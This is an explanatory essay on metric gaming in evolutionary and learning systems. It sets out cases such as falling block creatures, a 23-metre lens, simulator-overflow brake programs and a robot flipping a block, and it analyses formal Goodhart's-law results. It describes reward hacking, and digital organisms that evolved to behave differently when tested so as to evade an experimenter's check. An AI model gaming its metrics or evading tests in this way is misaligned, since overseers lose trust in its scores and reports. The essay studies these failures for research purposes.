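# Metric gaming in evolutionary and open-ended systems: faulty specification or a feature of optimisation?

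## Fitness functions, intended goals and what counts as gaming a metric

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that searches for solutions to a problem by imitating biological evolution. Engineers have used such programs to design lenses, robot gaits and aircraft brakes, and biologists use similar programs to study evolution itself. People who use them are often surprised to find that a candidate solution with an excellent, sometimes perfect, score does nothing its designer wanted. This is called metric gaming, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that does not serve the measure's purpose. Researchers agree that it is common but disagree about its cause, particularly whether a better measure would have prevented it or whether any process that optimises a measure strongly enough will end up gaming it.

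### Copying, varying, scoring, selecting

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differences in fitness. A computer can supply all three. The program stores each candidate in a population as a data structure that serves as its genome. It copies a genome and alters the copy, either by changing some values at random or by splicing in material from a second parent. It then builds what the genome describes, such as a robot's gait or a piece of code, runs it and scores it. High scorers become the parents of the next generation, the program discards most of the others, and the cycle repeats.

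In this loop, the designer's intentions can influence the population only through the score. Two candidates with equal scores have equal prospects, regardless of how they achieved those scores. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the evaluator, meaning the program, simulator, model or person that produces the score.

Lehman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of digital selection. Artificial selection works like animal breeding. A breeder who wants fast horses mates the fastest ones, and a researcher who wants a walking robot writes a *fitness function*, a rule that automatically gives a candidate's behaviour a numerical score, such as the distance the robot covers before it falls. Most engineering work uses this method. Digital natural selection is called open-ended because it has no fitness function or target outcome. Digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, compete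 for scarce resources such as processor time or memory, and those that manage to copy themselves leave descendants. Researchers mostly use this method to study evolution.

The score from a fitness function can diverge from the purpose behind it. In a digital ecosystem without a target, an organism that replicates faster by some outlandish trick has succeeded by the only standard in the program. It may still ruin the experiment by failing to meet a standard that is in the researcher's plans.

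### Karl Sims's falling creatures

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each creature had a body of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small network of computing elements that read its sensors and set the torque at each joint. Body and controller evolved together, so selection could act on both a creature's shape and its movements. A typical population had 300 members. The top fifth survived each generation, and the best of them had the most offspring. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, so it tested roughly ten to thirty thousand bodies.

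Sims hoped to evolve creatures that would move over land by pushing themselves along with limbs or wriggling like snakes. Lehman and colleagues recount that he scored each creature by its average velocity over the ground during a simulated life of ten seconds. The early populations instead grew tall and stiff, and fell over when the simulation started, which turned their height into speed. Some creatures added a somersault, which carried them further.

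Simple geometry shows why tall creatures scored well. Suppose the score is horizontal distance divided by time, and a rigid pole *H* metres tall topples about its foot. Its centre of mass ends up *H*/2 metres to one side, which over ten seconds is an average velocity of *H*/20 metres per second. A twenty-metre pole therefore scores one metre per second, the speed of a slow human walk, without any working joints. Doubling the height doubles the score. A creature with legs has to coordinate several joints before it gets anywhere, so a gait is much less likely to arise by mutation than a longer block.

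Sims kept the formula for speed but changed when scoring began. Each trial now started with friction and muscle forces switched off until the creature's centre of mass had settled at a stable low point. Without friction, level ground cannot push a falling body sideways, so the tumble did not add to the score. Later populations hobbled, hopped, crawled and dragged themselves along like inchworms. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a web page about the project, Sims mentions a reel of "bloopers" that shows "unexpected methods of cheating".

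The *intended objective* is the outcome the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. In this case, it is creatures that propel themselves. The *specified objective* is the measure that selection acts on, which here is average ground velocity over ten seconds. That measure is a *proxy* because it stands in for the intended objective and correlates with it imperfectly. Most things that cover ground quickly for ten seconds are moving under their own power, but a toppling tower is not, and selection favoured toppling towers.

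*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts the distinction in symbols. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, *G*(*s*) its value by the true goal, and *M*(*s*) its value by the metric. The person in charge wants to select states by *G* but lacks the knowledge to do so, and therefore keeps the states where *M* passes some threshold. A falling creature is a state with high *M* and low *G*. The paper treats evolution as one form of this selection pressure, in which the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely to appear in the next. Optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for high scores, therefore accumulates over generations.

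A high score reached in an odd way is not necessarily gaming. Sims used the word "walking" for any locomotion on land, and some of his successful creatures simply wagged an appendage in the air and rocked forward. The original score would have credited them and the creatures that fell over in the same way, by the ground they covered. But the rocking creatures produced the sustained movement under their own power that Sims wanted.

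### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Writers usually explain metric gaming with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone uses it as a target. The law comes from monetary policy. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Goodhart (1984) examined Britain's troubled experience with the system of monetary control it adopted in 1971. Central banks at that time wanted to control inflation and looked for a more manageable target. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a measure of the quantity of money) that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property boom and bust could explain some of that, but in most countries the breakdown was worst for the aggregate the central bank had targeted.

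At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon ...". In his first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" with some limited empirical observation behind it and no deeper analysis. Other versions have circulated since. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) gives a stronger one, in which a regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it for control. It cites the 1984 reprint, which Goodhart also cites for the weaker wording, so the stronger version may be a paraphrase that dropped "tend to".

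The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about the audit of British universities and drew on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability.

Campbell's law originated separately, in the evaluation of social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant think it arguably has the better claim to priority. The social scientist Donald Campbell stated it in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), and counted it as two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the social processes it is meant to monitor. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Forces under pressure to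 raise it corrupted the indicator by failing to record complaints. They also distorted the justice system by treating burglars more leniently in return for confessions to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed.

Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, but one comparison in it comes close to isolating the cause. People in Chicago trusted the census but not the voting figures, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He attributed this to the fact that jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

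These sentences make different claims. Goodhart's is a hedged claim about a statistical relationship between two quantities. Strathern's drops both the statistics and the hedge, and applies to any measure. Campbell's is a matter of degree, and it alone adds that the target damages the underlying activity as well as the measurement. It also depends on people having a stake in the figure. Goodhart similarly explains his own law by saying that the people under control change their behaviour because the target gives them an incentive to do so.

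Block creatures have no interests and do not know that a score exists, so Sims's case fits the wording of Goodhart's sentence better than it fits the usual explanation of it. It also differs from the case of the central banks, which had years of data showing that their aggregate tracked incomes. Sims had no earlier population of block creatures in which speed had gone along with locomotion. He expected the two to go together because they do in animals and machines, and that regularity failed. Manheim and Garrabrant use a definition loose enough to cover both cases, in which a Goodhart effect occurs whenever optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They name four mechanisms that can cause the collapse, only one of which needs an opponent with goals of its own.

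### Where the cases come from

Until 2018 most cases of gaming in evolutionary systems had never appeared in print. Researchers fixed the bug, reran the experiment and told the story at conferences. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for such stories to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Those who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are largely first-hand. The collection circulated from 2018 and was published in 2020.

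*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel also co-authored by Lehman and Clune, widened the search from evolution to machine learning in general. It includes reward hacking, which is metric gaming by a system that learns from a reward. The scientists involved recounted 16 of its 26 anecdotes for the first time. The rest come from papers, interviews and other public descriptions, with follow-up questions to the original researchers in some cases. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged demonstrations, in which testers build a scenario to see whether a model will blackmail or deceive someone, because they wanted behaviour that had turned up while researchers were working on something else.

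Both collections are good evidence that gaming happens in many kinds of system, and often of how a particular exploit worked and what stopped it. They cannot show how often gaming happens, because the editors selected for surprise and nobody submitted the uneventful runs in which the fitness function worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between the intended and the actual target of selection is "likely the most common way" digital evolution surprises its users. This is the impression of experienced people, and it concerns how common such gaps are among surprises, not among all runs.

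### What "specification" covers

Lehman and colleagues sorted their anecdotes into four groups, two of which concern gaming. They put Sims's falling creatures under "misspecified fitness functions" and another of his experiments under "unintended debugging". In the latter, Sims wanted to evolve fast swimmers. His simulator calculated motion with the Euler method, a simple technique that advances the physics in small time steps. The method worked well at ordinary speeds, but its errors accumulated when movements were very fast. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts rapidly, gained energy from these errors and swam at speeds no real body could reach.

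Whether Sims specified the swimming task badly depends on what counts as the specification. In the narrow sense, it is only the metric. Sims wanted fast swimmers and measured swimming speed, so the fault lay in the simulated water. In the broad sense, the specification is everything that defines the task: the metric, the simulator, the tests and the constraints on what a candidate may do. A faulty integration method is then as much a specification error as a badly chosen metric.

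The two senses are not always easy to separate. Sims fixed the falling problem by adding a settling period to the simulation, which could count as a change to the metric, because measurement starts later, or as a change to the world in which the metric applies. A case from chemistry is even harder to classify because the simulator was the metric. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put every atom on the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's side asked why the physics model had not ruled this out. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, though it could just as well be classified as a bug. *AI Finds A Way* similarly distinguishes systems that satisfy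 the letter of a task from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment, and Dharna and colleagues admit that their categories overlap.

Much of the argument over gaming depends on this choice of words. In the broad sense, the claim that all gaming comes from faulty specification is close to true by definition, because whatever a candidate exploited was part of the task as the designer set it up. The claim is empirical in the narrow sense, and the twitching swimmers are evidence against it.

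Widening the word's meaning also does not settle who decides what the task was. Campbell describes an experimental school programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. In their defence, they argued that the agreement set a higher score on that test as the goal, and that they had delivered it. Most people thought this scandalous, evidently because they took the intended objective to be education, whatever the contract said.

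There are four main views of metric gaming in cases like these. Some people attribute it to faulty specification. They think the designer wrote down the wrong objective, and that writing down the right one would end the gaming. Others think gaming is inherent in optimisation, because every imperfect measure diverges from its purpose once selection on it is strong enough. In their view, choosing the measure carefully can reduce the gap but never close it. Critics of fixed objectives think the mistake comes earlier, when the designer decides to steer an open-ended search by a set target. A fourth group thinks gaming is relative to intention. In their view, the search only does what selection does, and "gaming" describes a mismatch between the result and what some person had in mind.

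## The view that gaming reveals a faulty specification

People who blame the specification point out that the search found high scores, as it was meant to. They argue that if the designer dislikes the winning solution, the specification did not describe what the designer wanted.

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind argue that metric gaming in reinforcement learning reveals a faulty specification. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The researchers had gathered about 60 examples of metric gaming, which they call specification gaming. In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The agent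 learned to flip the red block upside down, which is much easier than stacking and raises the bottom face just as far if the two blocks are equally tall.

Krakovna and colleagues think that how to judge such a case depends on what the person wants from the agent. Flipping the red block is a good sign to someone testing learning algorithms, because the agent found a new way to reach the objective it was given, but it is a failure to someone who wants stacked blocks. They attribute this failure to "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". A fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but designers can easily forget one such condition.

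Lehman and colleagues make the same diagnosis for evolution. They say experimenters overestimate how well a number captures the quality they have in mind, and describe this as confusing the map (the metric) with the territory (the designer's intention).

The best evidence for this view is that, in several well-documented cases, designers kept the search as it was and changed the task, and the unwanted solutions went away. They had to change different things in different cases, so sorting the faults by where they lay is useful.

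### Faults in the metric

The 1990 International Lens Design Conference set a problem called the monochromatic quartet. Participants had to arrange four lenses of ordinary glass, with a combined focal length of 100 mm, to minimise the blur formed by light of a single colour arriving from three angles. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) reproduces the rules, which required each piece of glass to be at least 2 mm thick but set "no upper limit on the size of the lens". The best human entries fell into two families, and the organisers concluded that these were probably the best designs possible.

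An evolutionary search later beat the human entries with a lens system that nobody would build. Lehman and colleagues report that one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick and that it outperformed the earlier solutions by a factor of two. The team's own slides, *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007), give a smaller margin, with 23% less blur than the best human entry. They list the whole design as 23 metres long.

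The metric did not take length into account. The obvious repair is a limit on size, which the team had used before. In their 2002 search, Beaulieu and colleagues allowed no lens or gap to exceed 250 mm. The best design from that search was about 60 centimetres long and had a blur of 0.0016 mm, compared with 0.00167 mm for the 23-metre design. The two measurements may not be strictly comparable, but the extra 22 metres do not seem to have reduced the blur.

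The contest rules may not have been faulty. In *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), the designer of one human solution did not claim that it was practical either, because "the problem did not require it to be so". The organisers had explicitly waived a size limit, and their rules were faulty only for someone who wanted a lens they could manufacture.

A case from oil prospecting is clearer. Geophysicists set off an explosion near the surface, record the echoes and try to infer the layers of rock below. In *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, Schoenauer and Sebag describe an attempt to do this by evolving maps of the speed of sound underground. The fitness function was semblance, a standard criterion that measures how well the reflections line up horizontally, as they should if the map is correct. The domain experts recommended it as robust and requiring little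 computation.

For the trial, the researchers simulated echoes from an invented underground, so they knew its true layout. The search produced absurd layouts, such as slow layers sandwiched between very fast ones, and some of these had better semblance than the true layout. In the notation of Manheim and Garrabrant, the true state *s\** had the highest possible value *G*(*s\**), yet the search found false states with *M*(*s*) > *M*(*s\**). A flaw in the search can't explain this, because a perfect optimiser would also have rejected the true layout.

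Semblance had worked well for geologists because they never used it alone. They knew that the speed of sound does not jump wildly from one block of rock to the next and that sound does not travel slowly through deep rock, and they discarded any layout that broke these rules. Schoenauer and Sebag found no way to express such rules in their model, so they tried a different fitness function, which simulated the waves in full and compared the result with the recorded echoes. It did not reward the absurd layouts in tests on a coarse grid, but it needed far too much computation on a realistic one. They therefore kept semblance and used the full simulation to weed out the strange layouts, alternating five to ten generations on semblance with two to five on the simulation. The best maps had an average error of about 12% and took 200 hours of computing.

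### Faults in the data

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve small neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. According to Lehman and colleagues, each network encountered a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous, and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. The researchers reshuffled which objects were edible in every generation so that the networks could not inherit the answers.

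Networks evolved that scored very well with almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed without any information about the current object, by refusing whatever came after food and eating whatever came after poison.

The researchers fixed this by randomising the order of the examples. If food and poison are equally likely at each step, the reversing rule is right only half the time, and selection no longer favours it. The fault lay in the sequence of examples, so they did not have to change the fitness function, which had rewarded correct eating throughout.

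### Faults in the simulator

Sims's twitching swimmers gained energy from errors in the simulated physics, although the metric and test conditions were sound. Simple algebra shows why twitching gained them energy. Suppose a body part swings like a weight on a spring with angular frequency *ω*, and the simulator advances time in steps of *h* seconds. The Euler method calculates the next position from the current velocity, and the next velocity from the current force. The energy of the swing then grows by a factor of 1 + (*ωh*)² at every step, although a real frictionless spring would conserve it. Over a hundred steps, a slow movement with *ωh* = 0.01 gains about 1% in energy, while the energy of a fast one with *ωh* = 0.3 grows by a factor of more than 5,000.

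A separate error in the collision code threw the jumping creatures into the air when two corners of a creature's body touched in a particular way. Sims patched these faults, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

The software engineer Robert Feldt met a similar problem in 1997, when he evolved control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. According to *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), the program had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It also had to keep the force in the cable below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g, and the force on the aircraft's hook within structural limits. A simulator ran each landing and assigned penalties, and a perfect program would score zero.

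Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero, which counted as a very gentle landing. *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) gives a slightly different account, in which the programs returned "not-a-number", the value a computer uses for an undefined result, at a particular moment in the simulation. The two accounts may describe the same fault, since floating-point calculations that overflow often end in not-a-number. The landings were impossible in either case, because stopping an aircraft from 100 metres per second within 335 metres takes an average deceleration of about 1.5 g, which no controller can achieve without force.

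The whole population soon used the exploit. Feldt found the cause by tracing a single landing. He fixed the fault, checked the simulator again for similar ones and restarted the experiment with the same requirements.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs matter outside simulators too. They see the underlying problem as a failure of abstraction, in which the designer makes a false assumption about the world. For example, someone who builds a system to optimise road traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

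### Gaming as a source of requirements

If gaming exposes faults in a specification, designers can use it to look for them. Feldt drew this conclusion from the aircraft brake. His 2002 paper describes a workbench that searches for test inputs that make software behave in ways its developer has not yet seen. The developer marks each behaviour as right or wrong, and those marked right become part of the specification. Lehman and colleagues count Feldt's studies among the important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to programming tasks such as testing.

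Feldt also used evolved brake programs to question the requirements. He ran 400 of them on 10,000 simulated landings each. None exceeded the limit on cable force, so he suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. Failures on hook force clustered near certain combinations of mass and speed, because the requirements gave the limit only at those points. This raised the question of whether the client wanted a rule covering every aircraft. These programs were failing to meet the requirements rather than gaming them, but Feldt also treated their failures as information about the task. He warned that the failures might reveal more about evolved programs than about the problem, since programs written by people could fail in other places.

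A result can also look sensible while failing an unstated requirement. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) tried their method on a real commission for a camera lens, with a specification that capped the total length at 44 mm. They compared the evolved design with one on which experts had spent about 40 hours. Both met the specification, and the evolved lens had roughly half the blur. But when the team simulated small manufacturing errors, blur increased on average by 300% in the human design and 850% in the evolved one, which wiped out the evolved lens's advantage.

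Thibault and colleagues tried only 20 random variations of each lens, but the gap is large and the explanation is plausible. The criteria did not include robustness to manufacturing errors. An experienced designer rejects fragile shapes by feel, and the team admits that this judgement is hard to quantify. The team proposed adding manufacturing tolerances as a further objective. The defect in the 23-metre lens was obvious, but this one came to light only because somebody ran a check that was not in the specification.

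### Is the claim trivial?

Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, including even assumptions the designer never consciously made, "details that simply never occurred to the designer". After any exploit, somebody can therefore name an assumption that failed. This makes the view that gaming reveals a faulty specification close to true by definition, and a critic can object that it therefore explains nothing.

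Krakovna and colleagues come close to conceding this when they compare the flipped Lego block with a celebrated move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Go players learn to play a move called the shoulder hit on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that shocked players suspected an operator's mistake, but the move helped to win the game. Krakovna and colleagues attribute AlphaGo's move to a correct specification and the flipped block to an incorrect one, but they also place both on a single spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. If people judge a specification by whether they like the outcome, its correctness cannot explain that outcome.

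Defenders of the view can answer that it still helps designers decide where to intervene, which is in the task rather than the search algorithm. Sorting the faults by location narrows the choice further. For example, Ellefsen's team could not have removed the alternating order by rewriting its fitness function.

The claim can also be made falsifiable. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants) from the design specification (the objective actually built in) and the revealed specification (what the system does). They point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still fail for unrelated reasons. This suggests testing the claim by scoring the intended solution on the specified objective and comparing that score with the score of the solution the search found. If the intended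 solution scores lower, the specification was wrong. If the two score about the same, the specification left the choice open and the search took whichever was easier to reach. If the intended solution scores higher, the specification ranked the two correctly and the search failed to find the better one.

The true rock layout scored lower than the false ones, so the metric was fully misspecified in that case. In the Lego block and giant lens cases, the intended and unintended solutions seem to have scored the same. Sims's falling towers are harder for the view to explain. A creature that ran at three metres per second would have outscored any rigid tower less than 60 metres tall, so his original metric may well have ranked good runners above the towers he got. The towers won because they were easy to evolve. Put this way, the view is an empirical claim that is true of some cases and doubtful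 in others. The broad version avoids the doubtful cases only by defining them as misspecification.

The advice on where to intervene also has limits, because a single exploit can have several good fixes, and where we locate the fault depends partly on which fix is convenient. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Tiny robots evolved whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's corrective push made them vibrate across the floor. The team altered the simulated physics by increasing damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator set its time steps. They also restricted the candidates by raising the minimum body size.

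A faulty specification also does not explain why one search exploits it and another does not. Gagné and colleagues ran a different evolutionary method on the same quartet problem, also without a human in the loop. Their best lens was an ordinary size, and its blur of 0.00393 mm would have placed it in the middle of the 1990 field. The method that produced the 23-metre lens achieved a smaller blur. Krakovna and colleagues expect this pattern, since a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses. They conclude that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, but their reasoning also makes the strength of the search part of the explanation.

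## The view that gaming comes with optimising any imperfect measure

In the quartet problem, two searches worked under the same rules, and the stronger one found the stranger lens. Some people conclude that an imperfect measure and strong enough selection can produce gaming even when the designer has made no mistake.

On this view, a high score overstates how good the result is, and selecting harder on the score eventually makes the result worse. The first claim is modest and holds under almost all conditions. Whether the second, more alarming claim holds depends on what kind of errors the measure has.

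### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant name their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

Regressional Goodhart arises because measures contain error. If the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus random error, a candidate with a very high score is probably both good and lucky, so selection favours luck along with merit. Animal breeders face this problem in every generation because they see only an animal's performance, which depends on feed, weather and chance as well as inheritance. Walsh (2023), in the quantitative genetics lecture notes *Selection on Multiple Traits*, gives the example of a trait with a heritability of 0.5, meaning that inherited differences account for half of the variance. If the chosen parents are 10 units above the average, their offspring will be only about 5 units above it, because the other 5 units of the parents'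 advantage came from circumstances that they could not pass on.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. This can happen because the measure rests on a simplified model that omits terms that are small in the ordinary range. The errors in Sims's swimming simulator were negligible for slow strokes, but selection for speed led the population to fast twitching. It can also happen because the measure behaves differently beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. Feldt's brake simulator similarly recorded the most violent landings as gentle.

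In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to improve a measure, and the intervention breaks the connection that made the measure informative. Laying hens housed in groups sometimes peck one another to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the injuries. Suppose a breeder who wants peaceable hens judges each family by how many of its birds die. Trimming would reduce deaths in every family without making any hen more peaceable, so the breeder could no longer use deaths to tell aggressive families from peaceable ones.

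Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras for the reward. The closest evolutionary cases come from digital ecosystems, where organisms succeed by copying themselves, whatever the experimenter wants. Lehman and colleagues recount that the biologist Charles Ofria tried to remove fast-copying mutants by testing each one separately. Some organisms then evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, so they passed. They had no plan to deceive him, but copying themselves quickly helped them succeed and conflicted with his aim, so they evaded his test as a deliberate adversary would.

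An evolutionary algorithm that only scores candidates and discards the worst is always exposed to regressional and extremal effects, because these require only selection. Manheim and Garrabrant say "it cannot be avoided" only of the regressional effect. They trace part of the extremal effect to oversimplified models, which a designer could in principle improve. The regressional effect is therefore the one most plausibly inherent in optimisation, and it is also the mildest.

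### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose *M* = *G* + error, where *G* and the error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so *M* has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

A search now tests 1,000 random candidates and keeps the one with the highest *M*. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of *n* standard normal draws:

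(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

For *n* = 1,000 this comes to 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The goal and the error have the same distribution and contribute to *M* in the same way, so each accounts for half of the winning score on average. The winner's value on the goal therefore averages about 2.3.

| Candidates tested | Average winning score on *M* | Winner's average value on *G* | Average *G* if the search could select on *G* itself |
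|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The score is twice the true value in every row, and the gap widens as the search tests more candidates, so someone who took the score at face value would overestimate the true value by more and more. But the true value also rises in every row, so selecting on the imperfect measure does no damage. It only brings less improvement than selecting on a perfect one would, about 29% less here. Testing more candidates can make up the difference, since a search on *M* that tested roughly 250,000 would do as well on the goal as a search on *G* that tested 1,000.

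The split is equal because the goal and the error have equal variances. In general, the goal's expected share of a high score is Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(error)). If the error had three times the variance of the goal, only a quarter of the winning score would be expected to come from the goal, though that amount would still grow with the number of candidates.

### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation turns out so well because very large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked what happens under other distributions. They used the same formula, *M* = *G* + error, selected the top fraction of candidates by *M*, and studied those candidates as the fraction shrank towards zero. The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they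 get larger.

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, they found only a "very weak" Goodhart's law. The correlation between *M* and *G* among the survivors approaches zero, but extremely slowly if the error is small. For an error one tenth as variable as the goal, their formula implies that the measure stays informative until the designer keeps fewer than about one candidate in 5 × 10²¹.

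An exponential error has a thicker tail. To pass a high threshold *m*, a perfect candidate (*G* = 1) needs an error of at least *m* − 1, and a worthless one (*G* = 0) needs an error of at least *m*. Under an exponential distribution, the ratio between these two probabilities is the same for every *m* above 1. Raising the threshold therefore removes the same proportion of good and bad candidates, and the average goal among the survivors stops improving. If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this average levels off at 0.90 when the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58 when the average error is 1, not much above the 0.5 that a random choice would give. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection neither improves the goal nor harms it.

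A power-law error has an even thicker tail. Suppose the probability of an error larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−2.5, as in one of their examples. A perfect candidate is then 5.7 times as likely as a worthless one to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10, and about 3% more likely to pass a threshold of 100. Almost everything that passes an extreme threshold does so because of a huge error, which far outweighs the difference between a good candidate and a bad one. The average goal value among the survivors therefore rises at first, peaks and then declines. This is the strong form, in which further selection is harmful.

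In this model, as the threshold grows, the average goal value falls back to 0.5, the average in the unselected population, but no lower. Too much selection therefore loses the gains from moderate selection, and the designer does no better or worse on average than by picking at random.

However, the decline can start early. For a bounded goal and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole population. With a correlation of 0.9, this rule would allow discarding only about half of the candidates. Sims kept the top fifth in each generation, which under this rule would require a correlation of about 0.98 even for a single round.

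The tail of the goal's distribution matters as much as the tail of the error's. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, extreme scores come mostly from candidates with extreme values of the goal, and the correlation between measure and goal among the selected candidates approaches 1 as selection tightens. The measure then improves when it becomes a target, contrary to Strathern's sentence. Even where the error had the heavier tail, a power-law goal delayed the harm considerably. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, harm began only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

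Simulator bugs plausibly give evolutionary algorithms the dangerous kind of error, in which a few errors are enormous and the rest are small. Most candidates never trigger the bug, so their scores are roughly right. The few that do can score far higher than any legitimate solution could, as Sims's twitching swimmers did.

### When the error depends on the goal

All of these results except the worst assume that the size of a candidate's error is unrelated to its merit. Many exploits violate this assumption. For example, a block creature that gains its speed by being tall and rigid lacks the joints it would need for walking, so a large error goes with a low value on the goal.

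El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its thickest tail where the goal is worst. Almost all of the highest scores then go to candidates that do very badly on the goal, and the average goal among the selected candidates falls without limit as selection tightens. Checking the error's average or variance would not reveal the problem.

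El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system in which users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already been shown. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 random settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that scored highest on the measure achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the setting that served the goal best. They do not regard such a simple example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a good overall correlation is a poor guide to how well the setting with the highest measured score serves the goal.

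Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence altogether and worked through two cases. In one of them, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. For a high threshold *m*, the average goal among the survivors is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If the goal varies more than the measure's error, the surviving candidates keep getting better on the goal, without limit, as selection tightens, even though the correlation between measure and goal among them vanishes. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign.

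The denominator of the formula is the variance of *M*, which cannot be negative, so selection harms the goal only when *a* + *c*, the covariance between the measure and the goal, is negative. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, for example, each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point. In that case, high scores already went with poor results before any selection. When the quantities are jointly normal, selection never turns a helpful measure into a harmful one.

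In their other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The error follows a power law and depends on the goal, with large errors occurring mostly where the goal is low. Selection on *M* then drives the average goal down to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, the average falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. With errors of this kind, how they depend on the goal matters more than how often extreme ones occur.

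The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. In the 2024 paper, "weak" means that further selection is useless, and "strong" means that it is harmful. In the 2025 paper, "weak" means that the goal's average value stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, and "strong" means that it goes to its minimum.

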